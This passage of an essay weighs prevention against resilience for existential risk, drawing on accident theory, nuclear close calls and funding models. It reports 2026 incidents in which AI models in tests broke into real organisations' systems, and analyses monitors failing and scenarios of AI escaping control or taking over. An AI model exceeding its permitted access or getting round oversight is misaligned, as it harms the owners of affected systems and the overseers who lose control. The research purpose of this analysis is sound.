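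Dulac and colleagues find this test far too easy to pass, because almost any hazardous operation could fail at every second of the day. They also doubt that the examples refute Perrow. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, by dividing the sky into separate sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. The aircraft carriers were studied in peacetime, when crews could delay or cancel flights. La Porte himself wrote that people in such organisations know almost everything technical about their work, but the Space Shuttle's engineers did not. The Shuttle programme classed just over 4,000 components as critical, and more than 3,000 of them had waivers that allowed flights despite unresolved problems.

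Perrow's theory has problems too. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft in his most dangerous category, but Leveson and colleagues point out that commercial aircraft have a low accident rate, while oil refineries and chemical plants, which he put in a safer category, have high ones. Perrow acknowledged that he may have judged some systems' complexity partly by their accident rates, which would make the theory circular. He also treated backups as the main way to improve safety, but engineers can instead replace a dangerous material, separate parts that need not interact, or simplify the design.

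This weakens the claim that accidents are inevitable in a whole industry, but they may still be unavoidable in a particular design. Engineers can also limit the effects of accidents they didn't foresee. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which are useful whatever makes the ship sink.

### Nuclear weapons as the test case

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *Limits of Safety*, using American nuclear weapons as his case. This is a hard test for Perrow's theory, because few organisations have stronger reasons to avoid an accident than those that handle these weapons. If safeguards failed repeatedly even there, good management could hardly be enough to rule out failures elsewhere. Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found a series of close calls. According to a 2004 review of the book in the *AMMA Journal*, his cases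 include the Cuban Missile Crisis, the early-warning system, the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule in Greenland, and a nuclear alert in 1973.

The bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968 was carrying four hydrogen bombs. It was partly there to monitor the early-warning radar, so that commanders who lost contact with the base could find out whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. The bombs' conventional explosives went off in the crash, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed the base and looked like a Soviet attack. The flight, meant partly to prevent a false alarm, had created a new way for one to arise, as Perrow's theory would predict.

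Sagan took such cases as evidence against the optimists. Leveson and colleagues reply that the same history can support either side, because each close call shows how near the world came to disaster but also that something stopped it. Deciding between these readings requires knowing what stopped each event and how many other protections remained. The bombs near Thule had safety devices designed to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion. On the Soviet submarine B-59, by contrast, an officer whose consent was needed happened to be aboard.

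Leveson and colleagues (2009) counted more than 60 years without an accidental nuclear detonation, but that record does not establish how likely one is. If the chance had been 1% every year, independently, the probability of 60 years without a detonation would have been 55%. Even with a yearly chance of 5%, it would have been about one in 20. The history shows that nuclear safeguards fail, but it is consistent with either a substantial or a very small residual risk of an accidental detonation. It also leaves open whether a detonation would lead to war, let alone to an existential catastrophe.

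### What happened to AI safeguards in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. It later found the fourth, widened the search to about 481 million records, and found no other case as serious.

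The four incidents involved seven test runs, which were not independent failures because one outside partner had built all the tests and four of the runs repeated the same test against the same target. The failures were rare compared with the number of runs, but the company runs its models so often that rare failures can still occur.

Two protections failed in these incidents, the separation between the tests and the internet and the models' own judgement. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the separation had worked. It also concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real. Its checks before release had not indicated misbehaviour this severe, and it could not find a single root cause. AI developers therefore lack the nearly complete technical knowledge that La Porte described in high-reliability organisations.

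The tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that protect the released models, so the incidents are not evidence of how often every layer fails at once. When Anthropic later checked its monitoring systems against the incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. Another type of monitor would have missed the most worrying incident because that monitor depended on the same reasoning that had gone wrong in the model, so one fault would have defeated two protections, as with the Challenger's seals.

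In a simulated test based on the incidents, the model from the most worrying case was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models. Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict real-world behaviour. It found no sign in the original incidents that the models had coordinated with one another, pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

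Other companies' safeguards failed too. In the most prominent case, hundreds of OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that known control methods would have prevented this. In the *Singapore Consensus*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) likewise find that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but that preventing harm is not enough on its own.

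These findings are compatible, because every incident can be preventable even when some company is almost certain to leave out a precaution. The amount of residual risk then depends on what counts as feasible. A risk that engineers know how to remove may persist because companies have too little incentive to remove it, in which case better incentives would lower it.

In August 2026, Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that judgement in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's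 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report.

The incidents and the review firmly support the claim that some safeguards will fail. They support less strongly the claim that some risk of catastrophe will remain, because being unable to rule out a danger does not show that nobody can remove it. They do not support the claim that an existential catastrophe will happen.

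But METR's reassurance applies only to the models it considered. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe won't cause one even if every safeguard fails, but a more capable successor might. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that dangerous abilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, this time from AI that automates research, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

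## How does a failure that cannot be prevented change the return on the next dollar?

If no amount of spending can eliminate a risk of catastrophe, further prevention can reduce only the preventable part. As that part shrinks, each extra dollar spent on prevention removes less risk, and preparation may become the better use of money. But the unpreventable part may be too small to affect a budget, and preparation may do too little to be worth funding even when prevention can't reduce the risk any further.

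### Comparing layers by proportion

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability p that a particular hazard causes human extinction within some period, for example by 2100, as a product:

p = c·g·e

Prevention lowers c, the chance that the hazard causes a catastrophe. Response lowers g, the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global. Resilience lowers e, the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. The formula also works for other existential catastrophes if e stands for the chance of any permanent loss.

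Suppose that a preventive measure lowers c by a small amount Δc and leaves g and e as they were. The risk p then falls by Δc·g·e. Dividing this by p gives

Δp/p = (Δc·g·e)/(c·g·e) = Δc/c

Cutting any one of c, g or e by some fraction cuts p, the risk of extinction, by the same fraction. If c is 20% and e is 2%, lowering e by one percentage point halves the risk, while lowering c by one point reduces it by only a twentieth. A funder should therefore work out what share of each probability the next dollar would remove, and spend it on the layer where that share is largest, until another layer offers as much per dollar.

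This rule is practical because a funder can use it without knowing how large e is. In the interview *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Cotton-Barratt thought that years of research might lead him to put the chance of a collapsed civilisation going extinct above 10% or below 0.1%. A funder would have to settle that figure before estimating a refuge's benefit in percentage points. To estimate the benefit as a proportion, the funder needs to know only what share of the remaining risk the refuge removes, though that may also be hard to judge.

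Cotton-Barratt calls this a rule of thumb and uses it to look for neglected layers. He imagines that researchers have worked hard to keep dangerous pathogens away from terrorists, but have done no technical work on slowing an engineered pandemic once it has begun. The first work on slowing it might then achieve a larger proportional reduction than further work on access. Under the rule, layers where the probability is close to 100% are also poor targets, because halving such a probability may be very hard. For a large asteroid, g is close to one, so the money should go to deflection and food supplies instead of response.

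Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors note that their rule covers how to divide money between the layers for one risk, or for a fixed group of risks, but not between different risks. They also note that it leaves out interactions, in which strengthening one layer helps or harms another.

Howes (2020), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, extends the formula to several independent risks. If their probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance that at least one of them causes extinction is

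1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

When the risks are small, the total risk is close to their sum. Halving a 1% risk removes half a percentage point from the total, while halving a 0.001% risk removes a thousandth as much. A funder comparing measures against different hazards therefore has to multiply each proportional reduction by the size of the risk. Howes tried the logarithm of the odds as a scale on which equal steps would deserve equal spending, but was unsure whether it helped.

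### A worked example of residual risk

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the calculation works, and they do not estimate any real risk. A hazard has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody spends anything. Prevention can lower that chance only as far as a residual risk f. A funder has two units of money, and spends x on prevention and y on resilience, with these results:

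c(x) = f + (0.2 − f)·exp(−x)

e(y) = e₀·exp(−y/2)

The starting value of e is e₀. Response stays the same, so g multiplies every result equally and can be left out.

The next small amount spent on resilience always lowers e at a proportional rate of one half per unit, so a hundredth of a unit removes about half a percent of it. For prevention, the proportional rate is

(0.2 − f)·exp(−x) / c(x)

The numerator of this fraction is the risk that prevention could still remove, and the denominator is the total present risk of catastrophe. Prevention is therefore the better use of money as long as it could remove more than half of that risk.

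If there is no residual risk, all of the remaining chance of failure can always be prevented, and both units should go to prevention. If f is 0.05, three quarters of the chance can be prevented at the start. After 1.10 units of prevention, the chance has fallen to 10%, half of which can still be prevented, so the other 0.90 units should go to resilience. If f is 0.10, only half can be prevented at the start and less than half after any spending on prevention, so both units should go to resilience.

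| Residual risk f | Best spending on prevention | Best spending on resilience | Final risk | Final risk with prevention alone | Final risk with resilience alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.027·e₀ | 0.027·e₀ | 0.074·e₀ |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0 | 0.044·e₀ | 0.044·e₀ | 0.074·e₀ |
| 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.064·e₀ | 0.070·e₀ | 0.074·e₀ |
| 0.10 | 0 | 2 | 0.074·e₀ | 0.114·e₀ | 0.074·e₀ |

Mengesha's two claims are both true when f is 0.05. Prevention takes more than half of the budget and halves the risk, but after that the next dollar does more good in resilience. A funder with only one unit to spend should therefore put all of it into prevention. This agrees with Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors, who remark that spreading money across all the layers tends to be best only when the total budget is fairly large.

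When the residual risk f is 0.02, some failures still cannot be prevented, but the best plan is the same as when f is zero. With this budget, f has to exceed about 0.024 before any money should move from prevention to preparation. Redirecting the next dollar therefore requires showing that the residual risk is a large share of the risk left after the prevention already paid for, not just that prevention is imperfect.

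The residual share of risk at which resilience becomes the better choice depends on how well resilience works. If its proportional rate were a tenth per unit instead of a half, prevention would remain the better choice until nine tenths of the remaining risk was residual. At that lower rate, both units would go to prevention even with f at 0.10. The case for moving money to preparation therefore depends as much on evidence that preparation works as on evidence that prevention fails.

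### Converted risk and added risk

In the example, a higher f turns removable risk into residual risk and leaves the total at 20%. This would happen if engineers learned that they could not repair a dangerous flaw they had expected to fix. Each dollar of prevention would then remove less risk than they had hoped, while the first dollar of resilience would achieve as much as before.

Researchers might instead discover a new danger that nobody can prevent, on top of the danger they already knew about. The chance of a catastrophe would then be

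c(x) = f + 0.2·exp(−x)

Prevention now lowers c at a rate of 0.2·exp(−x). This rate does not depend on f, so for any given level of resilience, a dollar of prevention removes as many percentage points of risk as before. But a dollar of resilience removes more, because people are more likely to face a catastrophe they would have to survive.

This difference affects how much of a fixed budget should move between prevention and resilience. Adding a residual risk of 0.10 to the original 20% raises the starting chance of catastrophe to 30%, and prevention can remove two thirds of that. The first 0.69 units of the budget should then go to prevention and the other 1.31 to resilience. When the same 0.10 was part of the original 20%, prevention got nothing.

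Jones's model contained only one kind of spending, so an extra danger that nobody could remove did not affect the best amount to spend. When resilience is added as a second layer, the extra danger makes it more valuable. A funder with a fixed budget has to take the money for more resilience from prevention, but one who can raise more might pay for it without cutting prevention much. Risk that turns out to be harder to prevent is therefore a much stronger reason to move money out of prevention than risk that nobody had counted.

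### Locks and sprinklers

Economists have studied a similar choice for households and firms since 1972, when Ehrlich and Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* distinguished self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller if it happens. *Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, gives stronger doors and window locks as examples of self-protection, because they keep burglars out. A sprinkler system is self-insurance, because it limits the damage from a fire that has already started. Good brakes do both, since they prevent some car accidents and make others less severe.

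In the three-layer framework, self-protection corresponds to prevention and self-insurance to response and resilience together, which lower the expected harm from a catastrophe that has started.

Suppose that spending x on self-protection gives a probability of loss q(x), and spending y on self-insurance gives a loss of size L(y). Someone who cares only about the average outcome will want to minimise the expected loss plus the cost of both measures:

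q(x)·L(y) + x + y

If it is worth buying some of each, the best plan satisfies two first-order conditions:

−q′(x)·L(y) = 1

−q(x)·L′(y) = 1

The left side of each condition is the expected loss that one more dollar avoids, and the right side is that dollar. The return on self-protection rises with L, the size of the loss, and the return on self-insurance rises with q, the probability of the loss. Since self-protection reduces q and self-insurance reduces L, each lowers the absolute return on the other.

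For example, a warehouse has a 10% chance each year of a fire that would cost $1 million. Better wiring would halve that chance, saving $50,000 a year on average. If sprinklers already halve the damage from a fire, the wiring saves only $25,000. At a price of $30,000 a year, the wiring is therefore worth buying only if there are no sprinklers. Its proportional return is the same in both cases, because it halves the expected loss with or without sprinklers.

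This explains how success in one layer can weaken the case for spending on another without changing how the layers rank. A government that builds excellent refuges has less reason to spend its next dollar on prevention instead of on schools or hospitals. But if it has already set aside a fixed sum for reducing existential risk, the refuges do not change the proportional reduction in risk it can get from prevention. They affect how it should divide that sum only because it may have already used the best opportunities to build resilience.

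According to Courbage and colleagues, Ehrlich and Becker also found that market insurance replaces self-insurance but can, surprisingly, encourage self-protection. This has little bearing on existential risk, because no insurer could pay out after human extinction.

Later research on attitudes to risk does not clearly favour preparation over prevention. Courbage and colleagues report a 1985 finding by Dionne and Eeckhoudt that more cautious people always buy more self-insurance but not always more self-protection. Self-protection costs money even when the loss happens anyway, so it makes the worst outcome slightly worse. That result favours preparation, but in 1991 Briys and two co-authors showed that more cautious people may not buy more self-insurance if it might not work. The owner finds out whether it works only when the loss occurs, and may then have paid for nothing. Refuges and plans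 for rebuilding after a global catastrophe have this weakness, since nobody can test them under the full conditions they are meant for. The argument against self-protection is also weaker for extinction, because the cost of prevention hardly worsens an outcome in which nobody survives.

### Preparing only for the worst cases

Ceci and Cretarola (2025), in *Self-Protection and Self-Insurance for General Risk Models via a BSDE Approach*, note that some risks, such as major earthquakes, cyber-attacks and pandemics, can never be entirely avoided. They argue that reducing the frequency of such losses interacts closely with reducing their severity, so people with limited resources need to understand the trade-offs.

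*Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) shows how much the answer can depend on a person's measure of risk. In one example, a loss of size 1 has a 30% chance of happening. Self-protection can lower that chance, but not below 5%, and self-insurance can reduce the loss, but not below 0.2. Both become more expensive as the person buys more. The person judges the result by tail value-at-risk, the average loss across a chosen worst share of outcomes.

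If the person looks at the worst 30% of outcomes, the best plan lowers the chance of the loss from 30% to about 24% and its size by about 2%. If the person looks only at the worst 1%, the loss occurs in all of those outcomes, whether its overall chance is 30% or 5%, so self-protection, which lowers that chance, does not improve them. The best plan then leaves the chance at 30% and reduces the size of the loss by 7%.

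In Chong's example, the residual risk shifts all the spending to self-insurance, but only because the average over the worst 1% of outcomes is the same whether the disaster has a 30% or a 5% chance of happening. Someone using expected value would take that difference fully into account and buy neither measure, because even the first small amount of each costs about twice what it saves. Chong's result therefore supports moving money to preparation only for someone who cares about how severe the worst cases are and not how likely they are. That preference is poorly suited to existential risk, where the probability of disaster is most of what matters.

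Chong also allows the two measures to share costs. A security upgrade, for instance, might supply information that helps a company both block attacks and recover from them. If spending on one measure makes the other cheap enough, the best plan can include more of both. The required saving grows as the person concentrates on worse outcomes. On Chong's scale, the term for shared costs has to exceed 2 when the person looks at the worst half of outcomes, and 100 when the person looks at the worst 1%. The institutions Mengesha wants might share costs in this way, since a good system for reporting failures could help people both prevent the next one and respond to it. A funder should then compare the reduction in p from the whole system with its whole cost, and not credit that reduction to one layer.

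### Logarithmic returns

In the worked example, each unit spent on resilience lowered e by the same proportion however much the funder had already spent. Most work gets harder as the easy parts are finished. In an essay on setting research priorities, Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems. If R is the money spent and B is the benefit, then

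B = k·log(R) + constant

where k measures how much the field responds to money. Under this assumption each doubling of spending buys the same gain. Going from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The marginal return is k/R, so it falls in proportion to the total already spent.

Cotton-Barratt's example is medical research. If spending grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months every decade, each 3% increase in spending buys about 0.6 months. When the field is ten times larger, the same 0.6 months costs ten times as much.

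The law is only an approximation. Its explanation is that the opportunities in a field vary enormously in cost, and people take the best ones first. Cotton-Barratt finds support for it in American drug approvals, which have grown roughly linearly while spending on them has grown exponentially, but he accepts that this may have other causes. He expects returns to be higher than the law predicts when a field is very new and lower when it is nearly exhausted. Projects with a high minimum cost do not fit the law either. A vaccine campaign that needs billions of dollars gains almost nothing when its budget rises from $1 million to $2 million.

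To choose between layers, we can assume that each doubling of spending on a layer lowers its probability by a fixed proportion. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling halves c for prevention but lowers e by only a tenth for resilience. Funders already spend $100 million on prevention and $5 million on resilience. Another $1 million for prevention would lower c, and therefore p, by about 1%, while the same sum for resilience would lower e and p by about 2.7%. Doubling resilience spending has less effect than doubling prevention spending, but it costs $5 million rather than $100 million. Resilience remains the better choice until its budget reaches about $15 million.

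This calculation includes no residual risk. If spending is uneven enough, preparation can be the best use of the next dollar even when prevention could in principle remove all the risk, so Mengesha's conclusion could be right even if no failure is inevitable. In the illustration, prevention responds about 6.6 times as strongly as resilience to a given percentage increase in spending, but it already receives 20 times as much money, so the next dollar should go to resilience. If prevention received only five times as much, it should get the next dollar instead.

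Preparation also has diminishing returns. *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (2026) models how much harm a disaster would do if planners had strengthened health facilities beforehand. The first $100 million cuts both the economic loss and the disruption to services by more than half, and each later increment achieves less. The number of comparable disasters needed to recover the investment rises from about 0.11 at the smallest budget to 0.60 at the largest, so even the largest budget pays for itself within a single disaster. A planner who checked only whether the whole programme paid for itself would therefore keep approving more money without noticing how little the last part of it achieved.

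### When the layers fail together

The formula p = c·g·e still holds when the layers depend on one another, but only if e describes the catastrophes that get through the first two layers. If those catastrophes are unusually severe, an estimate of e based on typical catastrophes will be wrong.

Suppose that every catastrophe becomes global, so g is 1, and that a funder faces one of two equally likely worlds. In the mild world, prevention usually works, and a proposed resilience measure would lower e by 0.20. In the severe world, prevention usually fails, and the measure would lower e by only 0.01. These figures are also only illustrative.

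| | Mild world | Severe world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, c | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| Fall in e from the resilience measure | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| Fall in existential risk | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

Multiplying the average chance of catastrophe by the average fall in e gives a benefit of 0.034. The true benefit is 0.008, less than a quarter of that, because the measure works well mainly in the world where catastrophe is rare. If a catastrophe happens, there is a 92% chance that it happens in the severe world.

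The same dependence makes prevention more valuable. Suppose that without the resilience measure, e is 0.3 in the mild world and 0.9 in the severe one, and that a preventive measure would lower c by a tenth of its value in each. Calculated from averages, the benefit of prevention is 0.020, which makes it look worse than resilience. The true benefit is 0.028, more than three times that of resilience, so a funder who used averages would choose the wrong measure.

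Dependence can also favour resilience. Nobody can prevent a volcanic eruption, but stored food would help people survive the years when ash blocked the sun. If the resilience measure lowered e by 0.20 in the severe world and by 0.01 in the mild one, its true benefit would be 0.060, well above the 0.034 calculated from the averages. A funder needs to know how well preparation works against the hazards that prevention is most likely to miss.

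Layers of defence can fail together for the same reasons that individual safeguards can, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that recovery may need the same resources as prevention. One disaster can also weaken the defences against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two aircraft. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion forced aircraft to taxi on the runway used for take-off.

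Prevention can affect e by changing which catastrophes remain. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if a measure mostly prevents the disasters from which people could recover, the chance of recovery from the remaining ones goes down, even though the total risk falls. Suppose there is an 8% chance of an accident that would become existential one time in twenty, and a 2% chance of an attack that would do so half the time, for a total existential risk of 1.4%. Halving the chance of the accident cuts the chance of any catastrophe by 40%, from 10% to 6%, but cuts existential risk by only about 14%, to 1.2%. Halving the chance of the attack cuts the chance of any catastrophe by only 10%, but cuts existential risk by more than a third, to 0.9%. The proportional rule gives the right answer only if the funder accounts for such changes in e.

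Some existential outcomes might also occur without the kind of catastrophe the formula describes. Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for these outcomes, such as people gradually handing decisions to AI until they cannot take them back. Refuges and food stores would not help in that case. They might also help little against an AI system that had already defeated strong safeguards, since the same abilities could help it overcome the later layers of defense.

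## Can resilience help against AI that is outside human control?

Shelters and stockpiles help against pandemics and volcanic winters, which kill only people who are exposed to the pathogen or run out of food. But a hostile AI system might look for survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the danger from a deliberate actor that tries to reach everybody "agency risk". Such an actor could anticipate survivors' plans and act against them, so the last layer of defence might stop very little.

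Their example is an AI system that improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Prevention is hard because nobody yet knows of a learning method that would behave this way. Response is hard because one algorithmic improvement could suddenly make the system far more powerful, leaving few chances to intervene. Resilience is hard because the system would pursue any survivors.

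Agency risk means that e in the formula p = c·g·e is close to one and hard to lower, so a funder comparing proportional reductions should usually spend elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors still suggest resilience measures that would work after infrastructure and social order had broken down, such as self-sufficient, permanently occupied underground refuges. Isolation and supplies may be enough for people to survive a pathogen, but to survive an AI that is pursuing them, they would also have to stay hidden or hold out against it.

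The objection applies to measures that help people after an AI system has won. Measures that stop it from winning count as response and need a separate argument.

### Only one attempt

Some researchers think response would fail too. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that humanity gets one attempt at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because a bad enough failure would kill everyone. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a gap between "before" and "after". In the "before" period, engineers can test their ideas on AI because it is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction. Those ideas have to work the first time in the "after" period, when any attempt by AI to kill everyone would succeed.

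Yudkowsky compares this with space probes, which engineers cannot reach after launch. Engineers could repair some faults in NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars by sending software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA never regained contact, so it could not send another update to correct the error.

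Yudkowsky's other main example is France in 1940. The French army fought many battles and could learn from each, but it had only one chance to keep Germany from conquering the country. France regained its independence four years later because powerful allies remained outside German control. Humanity would have no such allies if a hostile AI system defeated it as a whole.

Yudkowsky anticipates the reply that there could be a backup, such as other superintelligences that restrain a hostile one. He answers that the backup is part of the single attempt, since nobody could try another plan if it failed. He compares backups to an aircraft's wings, which do not abolish gravity. He is right that a plan with backups is still one attempt, but the backups may make it more likely to succeed, just as wings keep an aircraft in the air. Yudkowsky thinks developers understand AI too poorly for that to be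 enough, and that a wise engineer would not try to build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. His conclusion therefore supports prevention.

The AI researcher David Krueger argues in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026) that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. But some forms of resilience might lower the chance of extinction. Whether they could work against a hostile superintelligence depends on whether it would succeed in overthrowing humanity. A Lawfare review lists this among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

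### Raising the takeover threshold

Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* describes resilience measures as those that raise the "takeover threshold", the level of capability an AI system would need to disempower humanity. This threshold depends on the world as well as the system. An AI system might be able to take over a society that runs its power grid, weapons and communications on the same software, but fail in one that keeps them separate and under human control.

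Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one ending, a superintelligence kills most people with engineered pathogens, then uses drones to kill the few survivors in bunkers and on submarines. Buterin accepts the scenario's rapid technological progress but asks why the defenders would not benefit from it too.

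For example, Buterin suggests that cleaner indoor air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, immediate tests for infection by a further factor of three, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Multiplied, these give a factor of 18. Buterin expects a total reduction of 10 to 20 times, which he says is enough to stop even measles. By the usual estimates, a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, and an outbreak shrinks only once that number falls below one. Stopping measles would therefore take a reduction near the top of Buterin's range.

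He does not expect such defences to give humanity an easy victory, but thinks that even the likelihood of a partial failure could deter an AI system that already held a powerful position. Some preconditions he names are that the hostile system does not control all the authorities in charge of physical security, cannot disable all their defences at once, and does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

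In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replies that these conditions would probably not hold. In the scenario, the most capable AI systems are all misaligned, but the company and government using them trust them. Abram Demski adds in the same discussion that those systems would be the ones supplying the defensive technology, so people could not count on it to work. Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly rival AI could set up countermeasures in time, but thinks it would probably lose if it were six months behind. Tom Davidson thinks a six-month gap is tolerable, because taking over and building physical infrastructure would both take years. Lukas Finnveden points out that several misaligned superintelligences might cooperate against humanity, so having many rival systems is not enough.

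The dispute shows how much this kind of response depends on prevention. Work on making AI trustworthy may fail with the leading system but succeed with a rival system, which could then supply the defences. If it fails with every system, better air filters and sensors may still help, but people would have to build and run them without much trustworthy help from AI.

A higher threshold may also only delay a takeover. Suppose capability could be measured on one scale and doubled every year. A safeguard that made takeover require four times as much capability would delay the first possible takeover by two years. If progress stopped before AI reached the new threshold, the safeguard would remove the danger for good. Otherwise, its value would depend on what people did with the two years. Buterin still supports slowing the development of superintelligence and making AI systems behave better.

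### Making an impossible recovery merely costly

Gruetzemacher divides loss of control into cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. He proposes two forms of resilience.

The first is meant to make recovery extremely difficult where it would otherwise be impossible. Experts would list the conditions people need to regain control, and engineers would build infrastructure that preserves those conditions. For instance, robots might have a hardware check that stops them working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation from equipment under human control. Large power plants and grids might keep a physical shutdown that nobody could override through a computer network. Gruetzemacher argues that designers would not have to outwit a superintelligence if such protections rested on physical and mathematical limits that it could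 not get around. The superintelligence would then have to use less certain methods, which might fail or reveal what it was doing.

His second form prepares society to survive the containment measures themselves. Cutting off electricity to stop an AI system could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, and leaders who expected this might hesitate too long. Secure food and medicine supplies and a more robust power system would make them more willing to act.

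A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let q be the chance that the threat is real and will otherwise succeed, s the chance that a shutdown stops it, L the deaths from a takeover and C the deaths from the shutdown. The shutdown saves lives on average if

q·s·L > C

or, equivalently, if q is greater than C/(s·L). Suppose that a takeover would kill all eight billion people, and that a shutdown would kill 100 million and work half the time. Leaders should then order it once q exceeds 2.5%. If preparation reduced the deaths from a shutdown to 10 million, they should order it once q exceeds 0.25%. These numbers are invented, but they show that preparation can justify acting on much weaker evidence. They also show its price, since leaders would shut things down for more false alarms. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before the most drastic shutdowns, but accepts that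 leaders may not be able to get it quickly.

Under the three-layer definitions, both of Gruetzemacher's forms of resilience are largely response, because they help people stop a system that has already escaped control. The second also counts as resilience where it helps people survive a global disaster. Stored food would do little to protect survivors from an AI system hunting them, but by making a shutdown bearable, it could help stop that system from winning.

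Gruetzemacher's framework is more a research plan than a tested defence. His examples assume that today's secure systems would remain secure against a superintelligence. He leaves out how people would detect and confirm a loss of control. He notes that many of the measures may do little unless countries adopt them widely, and he does not know which organisation could manage the work.

### How capable is the system?

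If a system has limited abilities and depends on a single data centre, its developers may be able to shut it down themselves. Such a system would be far below the takeover threshold, so raising that threshold would add little. Gruetzemacher expects that even this system could do serious damage, for example by spreading malicious software, so good incident response would still be useful. The break-ins of 2026 were closer to this case than to a takeover.

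Human-level systems could be much more dangerous in large numbers. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, imagine millions of them controlling weapons systems and large parts of the economy, and competing with people for power. Their strength would come largely from their numbers and the positions people had given them. Gruetzemacher similarly judges the danger from a hostile system by its capability and how deeply it is embedded in critical infrastructure. Resilience measures look most promising against such systems. Keeping AI out of weapons control would remove some of their means of attack, and physical barriers that stop human intruders might stop systems of similar ability.

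The case for resilience is weakest against AI far more capable than people. Cappelen and colleagues argue that oversight must become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, but that there are limits to how reliable people can make it. Demski thinks a superintelligence would probably choose a better method of attack than any people could think of. Gruetzemacher answers that no intelligence can break physical limits. That answer works for any single protection that depends on such a limit, but a whole society's defences also rely on people, who make mistakes and can be persuaded.

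Even so, resilience need not work against every kind of system to be worth funding. Suppose superintelligent systems account for 75% of the existential risk from AI and less capable systems for the rest. Measures that halved the risk from less capable systems, and did nothing about superintelligence, would cut the total by 12.5%. If superintelligence accounted for 98% of the risk, the same measures would cut the total by only 1%. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument in full might still disagree with him about resilience if they expected much of the danger to come from less capable systems.

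### Dangers without a pursuer

Many of the dangers from AI do not involve an agent that hunts survivors. A terrorist group might use AI to design a pathogen, but once released, it would spread like any other. Isolation and stored food would be as useful as in a pandemic that began without AI. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the literature, finds it unclear whether pandemics or nuclear war are plausible causes of extinction. If they are not, e is already low for this kind of misuse, and most of the benefit of further preparation would come from saving lives.

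*No Place to Hide?* compares how well different parts of the world would withstand pandemics, large cyberattacks, nuclear war and several other hazards. It finds that no place is resilient to all of them. Australia does well against the widest range, but it would still need trade and cooperation with other countries. Isolation, growing enough food and avoiding single points of failure help against many hazards, though some helpful qualities conflict with each other.

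In an accident, many AI systems might interact too fast for people to intervene, as trading programs do in a sudden stock-market crash. Because no opponent is resisting, the process should stop once something breaks the connections between the systems. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for this, modelled on the rules that halt share trading during a steep fall and the mechanisms that shut down nuclear reactors. If a breaker itself fails, it should disconnect the systems. Against a hostile system, he prefers deliberate measures that authorities keep in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone.

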